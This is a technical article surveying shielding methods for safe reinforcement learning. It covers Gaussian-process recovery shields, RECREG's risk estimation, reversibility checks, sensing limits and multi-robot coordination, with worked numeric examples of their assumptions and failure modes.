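Overestimating the strength of the brakes by about 5% is enough to cause a crash. A designer can add a safety margin but has to know how large to make it. One approach is to learn the dynamics from data, together with an estimate of how wrong the predictions may be.

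### A chain of ellipsoids

The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* learns one Gaussian process for each state variable. Each predicts how much its variable will change in the next step, given the current state and action. The prediction's margin of error is narrow near states that the system has often visited and wide elsewhere, so the shield tends to reject actions that lead into unfamiliar territory.

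Instead of a single simulated trajectory, the check computes a chain of regions:

1. Start from the measured state and the known spread of the sensor noise.
2. Predict the average state μ and the covariance matrix Σ after the learned action, and again after each backup step. The matrix Σ records how uncertain each variable is and how their errors are linked.
3. Around each average, draw an ellipsoid meant to contain the true state with the required probability.
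4. Approve the learned action only if every ellipsoid lies within the safe states and the last one lies within the invariant set.

The ellipsoid consists of all states x with

(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ≤ z²,

where z is about 3.72 for a required probability of 99.99%. If safety means keeping variable i between aᵢ and bᵢ, the test comes down to two comparisons:

μᵢ − z√Σᵢᵢ ≥ aᵢ and μᵢ + z√Σᵢᵢ ≤ bᵢ.

The backup policy is linear because a Gaussian distribution passed through a linear rule stays Gaussian. The learned dynamics generally change the distribution's shape, but the shield computes only the new average and covariance, an approximation called *moment matching*.

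### What the guarantee assumes

The safety theorem needs four things:

- A small change in the state changes the dynamics and the backup action by only a bounded amount.
- The model is *calibrated*, which means that with high probability its real errors stay within a fixed multiple of its stated uncertainty at every step of the recovery.
- The predicted states are close enough to Gaussian for their other features to be negligible.
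- The designer supplies a linear backup policy and a set that is invariant under it.

The last item limits the claim that the dynamics are unknown. For the cart-pole and Mountain Car, the researchers computed both the backup policy and the invariant set from the environment's equations. An engineer who doesn't know a machine's dynamics would have to get the policy and the set another way.

To test the Gaussian assumption, they drew 5,000 samples of the predicted state at each step. The samples passed at most of the reported steps in Mountain Car and the cart-pole. In the obstacle tasks, they failed the test for asymmetry at every step from the twelfth to the twentieth, the last reported. With 5,000 samples, such a test detects even slight asymmetry, so these failures don't make the predictions useless. But the shield depends on the outermost 0.01% of the distribution, where 5,000 samples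 contain on average half a point, so the tests provide little information about that region whether the samples pass or fail.

Calibration is harder to judge. Suppose past data put the cart's braking at 4.5 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the true value is 4. The model then overestimates the braking by the same amount at every step. But the formula for Σ adds the model's uncertainty at each step as if the errors were independent and partly cancelled out. When the cart brakes from 9.3 m/s, the standard deviation of its stopping distance is about 0.14 m if the errors are independent, and 0.53 m if every step shares the same error. With the smaller figure and z = 3.72, the shield would require 10.1 m of track, so it would approve a state with 10.3 m left even though the cart would need 10.8 m to stop.

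The sampled check of Bastani and colleagues can avoid this mistake because it also works with uncertain parameters, so each simulation can use the same braking strength throughout.

Another weakness of the theorem is that its proof doesn't add up the errors from each step. Each ellipsoid leaves out 0.01% of the possibilities at its step, but a recovery has to succeed at every step, so over 100 steps the omissions could add up to 1%. Li and Bastani do add up such errors in their tube method.

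### Ten tasks, and a robot that stood still

The researchers tested the shield on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs per task. At the end of training, the observed safety probability was 1.000 in every task, but in the tasks whose learning curves they discuss, the learned policy was still unsafe on its own.

Early in training, before the models were calibrated, the shield let some violations through. This seriously limits its use on a real robot, because the first data come from random actions and the shield is least reliable when data are scarce. An engineer would need a safe way to collect the first data, or an older model to start from.

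The comparison favoured ordinary and dynamic model predictive shielding, which received the exact dynamics and ran without disturbances. The Gaussian process shield still achieved a higher return than either in Mountain Car, at 91.3. In a cart-pole task that rewarded movement, its return was only 30.7, against 43.2 for ordinary and 65.1 for dynamic shielding. In one obstacle task, a method that only penalised violations during training had a return of 34.2, against 22.9 for the Gaussian process shield, but the penalty method's observed safety probability was zero.

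The hardest task used the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables and three motors. It earns one point for each step it stays upright, up to 1,000 steps, plus a bonus for moving forward. The shield intervened at every step, and the robot never fell. It scored 1,000, the full reward for staying upright, with no bonus for moving forward.

The cause was the invariant set. Starting from the robot's resting posture, the researchers repeatedly doubled a size parameter and ran 256 random simulations to check whether the robot stayed inside the region. The largest region that passed was tiny compared with the robot's range of movement, so the check found almost no states recoverable, even with a horizon of 100 steps. The region also has not been proven invariant. If the simulations were independent, 256 successes would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 1%.

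Hopper's perfect score is therefore evidence that the backup policy can hold the robot upright. It barely tests the learned model, because the shield never had to correctly classify a hop as safe.

### Estimating the risk itself

Goodall and Belardinelli, who also developed the Gaussian process shield, learn the backup policy too in *RECREG* (2026). RECREG trains one policy to earn reward and a backup policy to minimise the probability of ever breaking a safety rule. The shield allows the first policy's action if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below the threshold for that step.

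The rules can concern sequences of events, as in the water tank example. A small automaton tracks how far a possible violation has progressed, and RECREG adds the automaton's state to the state of the system. The rule "return to the surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver" requires an automaton with 31 states.

RECREG has no invariant set in which a simulated recovery could end. Goodall and Belardinelli instead assume that if an action followed by the backup policy is too risky over unlimited time, it is already too risky within a known number of steps, H. This is plausible for a car that can no longer stop, since it will soon crash. For a slow leak, H might have to be very large. If the designer sets H too low, the check accepts states from which a violation occurs after more than H steps.

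The method has three modes for problems with a manageable number of states, and an extension for larger ones.

| Mode | How it obtains the risk | What remains of the guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | computes it from known transition probabilities | holds from the first step of training |
| Model-based | counts observed transitions, then computes the risk from the estimated probabilities | holds with high probability once the agent has enough data on every action in every state |
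| Model-free | updates a table of risks after each step, without a model | holds in the limit of endless training |
| Deep learning | simulates recoveries in a learned world model | holds only if the world model is accurate enough |

The exact mode also requires the backup policy to be safe enough from every initial state. The learned policy can be any policy, as in model predictive shielding.

For the model-based mode, the theorem asks for a number of visits to every pair of state and action that grows in proportion to

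(H/ε)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ).

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, ε is the allowed modelling error and δ is the probability that the estimate is off. With 100 states, four actions, H = 20 and ε = δ = 0.01, the expression is about four billion, ignoring a constant factor. The agent would also have to try the fatal actions, because the condition covers every state-action pair. Collecting data this way on a real machine is unworkable, although the method may need less data in practice.

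The model-free mode stores a table of estimates Q(x, u) of the probability of a violation within the horizon. After each step, it moves the estimate towards 1 if a violation has just occurred, and otherwise towards the stored estimate for the next state under the backup policy, with one fewer step remaining. The check then only has to compare the estimate with the threshold. But the check is unreliable until the estimates are accurate, and the theorem gives no bound on how long that takes.

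RECREG also assigns a value of zero to any action the shield rejects. Otherwise, if the shield mistakenly allowed a high-reward but dangerous action early in training, the policy might keep proposing it long after the shield had started to block it. All rewards are zero or positive in the theorem, so a rejected action is never valued above a permitted one.

In tests on small grid worlds and similar problems, with ten training runs each, the model-based and model-free modes usually reached the required safety level. They mostly missed it in problems with more states. Goodall and Belardinelli also compared the exact mode with ProbShield, a method that divides the remaining risk among the possible next states. The exact mode got more reward in all four tasks. In one of them, its observed safety was 95.1%, below the required 96% by about the reported margin of error.

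### Recoveries in a learned world model

A robot with a camera receives images rather than a list of distances and speeds. For such cases, RECREG uses DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system with a *world model*. The world model is a neural network that compresses the images seen so far into a list of numbers, called the *latent state*, and predicts how each action will change it.

The world model gets one extra output, which estimates whether a latent state breaks the safety rule. The check starts from the current latent state, applies the learned action and then follows the backup policy for H steps. It does this many times in parallel and averages the predicted violations to estimate the risk. The world model does not need to generate the images the robot would see. Since the latent state summarises the past, this version also needs no separate automaton.

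The extra output comes from *approximate model-based shielding*, an earlier method by Goodall and Belardinelli. The check is approximate because it depends on learned estimates of what the images mean, what will happen next and whether it is safe. If a cart has never encountered a glass wall, its world model may represent the glass as free track. A good shield may make such errors worse, since it leaves the network with few violations to learn from.

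Goodall and Belardinelli tested this version on Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers before its oxygen runs out. Over five training runs, RECREG earned more reward than approximate model-based shielding and a version of DreamerV3 that penalised violations. Its violation rate was low but not guaranteed to be zero. For one of the two rules they tested, even the unconstrained agent had a low violation rate, because playing well mostly meant obeying the rule.

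### When nobody has listed the unsafe states

All these checks need a definition of safety, or at least examples of violations. For a robot crossing rough ground, an engineer may have a simulator that shows when the robot gets stuck, but no formula for the states that lead to it getting stuck. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* proposes using *reversibility* instead of a definition of safety.

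This method assumes that a system can never leave the unsafe states once it has entered them. So if the robot can get from its next state back to its present, safe state, the next state can't be unsafe. The shield applies the proposed action in the simulator, then searches for a sequence of actions leading back. It tries many random sequences and improves the promising ones, so it needs only a simulator that it can query, not equations. If the shield finds a way back, it approves the action. Otherwise it gets another action from the learned policy, and it ends the training run after a set number of failures.

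Hardly any plan returns to exactly the same state, so the method accepts a plan that returns to within a set tolerance of it. In one experiment, a simulated robot moved at random among 15 obstacles, making up to three million decisions for each of two tolerances. The check disagreed with the true safety rule 264,064 times with the smaller tolerance and 27,974 times with one twice as large, and every disagreement was a false refusal. But a larger tolerance makes false approvals more likely, because a state close to a safe one may be unsafe.

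In a cart-pole task that rewarded leaning the pole as far as allowed, an ordinary agent broke the limit in 77.3% of training episodes. The agent with the reversibility check never did, and its reward was close to that of an agent whose shield used the true rule. An agent that learned to predict reversibility, instead of planning a way back, broke the limit in 35.1% of episodes.

In these tasks, a violation ended the run, so unsafe states were permanent by construction, as the check assumes. Many real violations aren't permanent. A car that breaks the speed limit can slow down again, so the check would approve the speeding. If the state contains only a robot's position and speed, the check would also approve knocking somebody over, because the robot can back away and return to its earlier state.

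The check can also reject safe actions. A cart without a reverse gear can never return to an earlier position, so the check would reject every movement, however much track lay ahead. Model predictive shielding would let the cart move because it requires only a safe place to stop.

### Stopping within sight

Even with a perfect model of the cart, a shield can miss a wall hidden around a corner. Bastani and colleagues tested their shield on a simulated bicycle in a hallway. The bicycle sensed the walls with LIDAR, which measures distances with laser beams, and it always had to be able to stop within the region it could currently sense.

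The rule treats everything out of sight as unsafe. With brakes of 5 m/s², a cart that sees 10 m ahead may travel at up to 10 m/s. If a corner cuts the view to 2.5 m, the limit falls to 5 m/s, and the cart must slow down before it gets there. It is still safe to refuse an action because the stopping path from the previous check lies in space the sensor has already shown to be free.

Bastani and colleagues repeated the test with a higher maximum speed, without retraining the policy. They report the same trends as for their other tasks but don't give the values in the text. The rule requires stationary obstacles, such as the walls in this test, because something coming around the corner could hit the bicycle even after it stopped.

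Uncertainty about the system's own position is easier to handle. If the designer knows how likely each possible starting state is, every simulation in the sampled check can begin from a different one. An action then passes the check only if recovery works from all the sampled positions.

### Other robots and people

*MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) extends model predictive shielding to several robots, and *Safe human-interactive control modulo fault* (Inala and colleagues, 2021) extends it to robots that interact with people. According to Bastani and colleagues, both methods assume that the robots' dynamics are deterministic. When other agents are present, a shield also needs an assumption about what they will do. How much room the cart needs depends heavily on this assumption. In one example, two carts on the same track both travel at 9 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s².

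| Situation | Assumption about the other cart | Gap needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Following it | it brakes at no more than 5 m/s², and the follower reacts 0.1 s later | 0.9 m |
| Following it | it may stop dead | 8.1 m |
| Approaching head-on | it brakes fully at the same moment | 16.2 m |
| Approaching head-on | its driver brakes fully after one second | 25.2 m |
| Approaching head-on | it may never brake | no gap is enough |

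The last assumption requires no trust in the other driver, but under it the cart can't share the track at all. The other assumptions allow the cart to move, but put it at risk if the driver doesn't behave as assumed.

With several robots, the designer can supply every backup policy, so the check can simulate all of them, but each robot can't check its own action separately. Suppose the two carts approach each other with 18 m between them, and both learned policies choose to accelerate at 3 m/s² for 0.1 seconds. Each shield assumes that the other cart will brake and calculates that the carts need 17.7 m to stop, so both allow the acceleration. If both carts accelerate, they need 19.1 m and collide. The shields have to check the two actions together, or agree in advance which cart may use its learned policy.

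A designer cannot give people a backup policy to follow, so the shield has to rely on a forecast of what they will do, such as a driver braking within one second. Its guarantee covers only people who behave as forecast. The Gaussian process shield has a similar limit with moving obstacles. It can include them if their motion is known, but its developers describe learning an unknown motion as an open problem.
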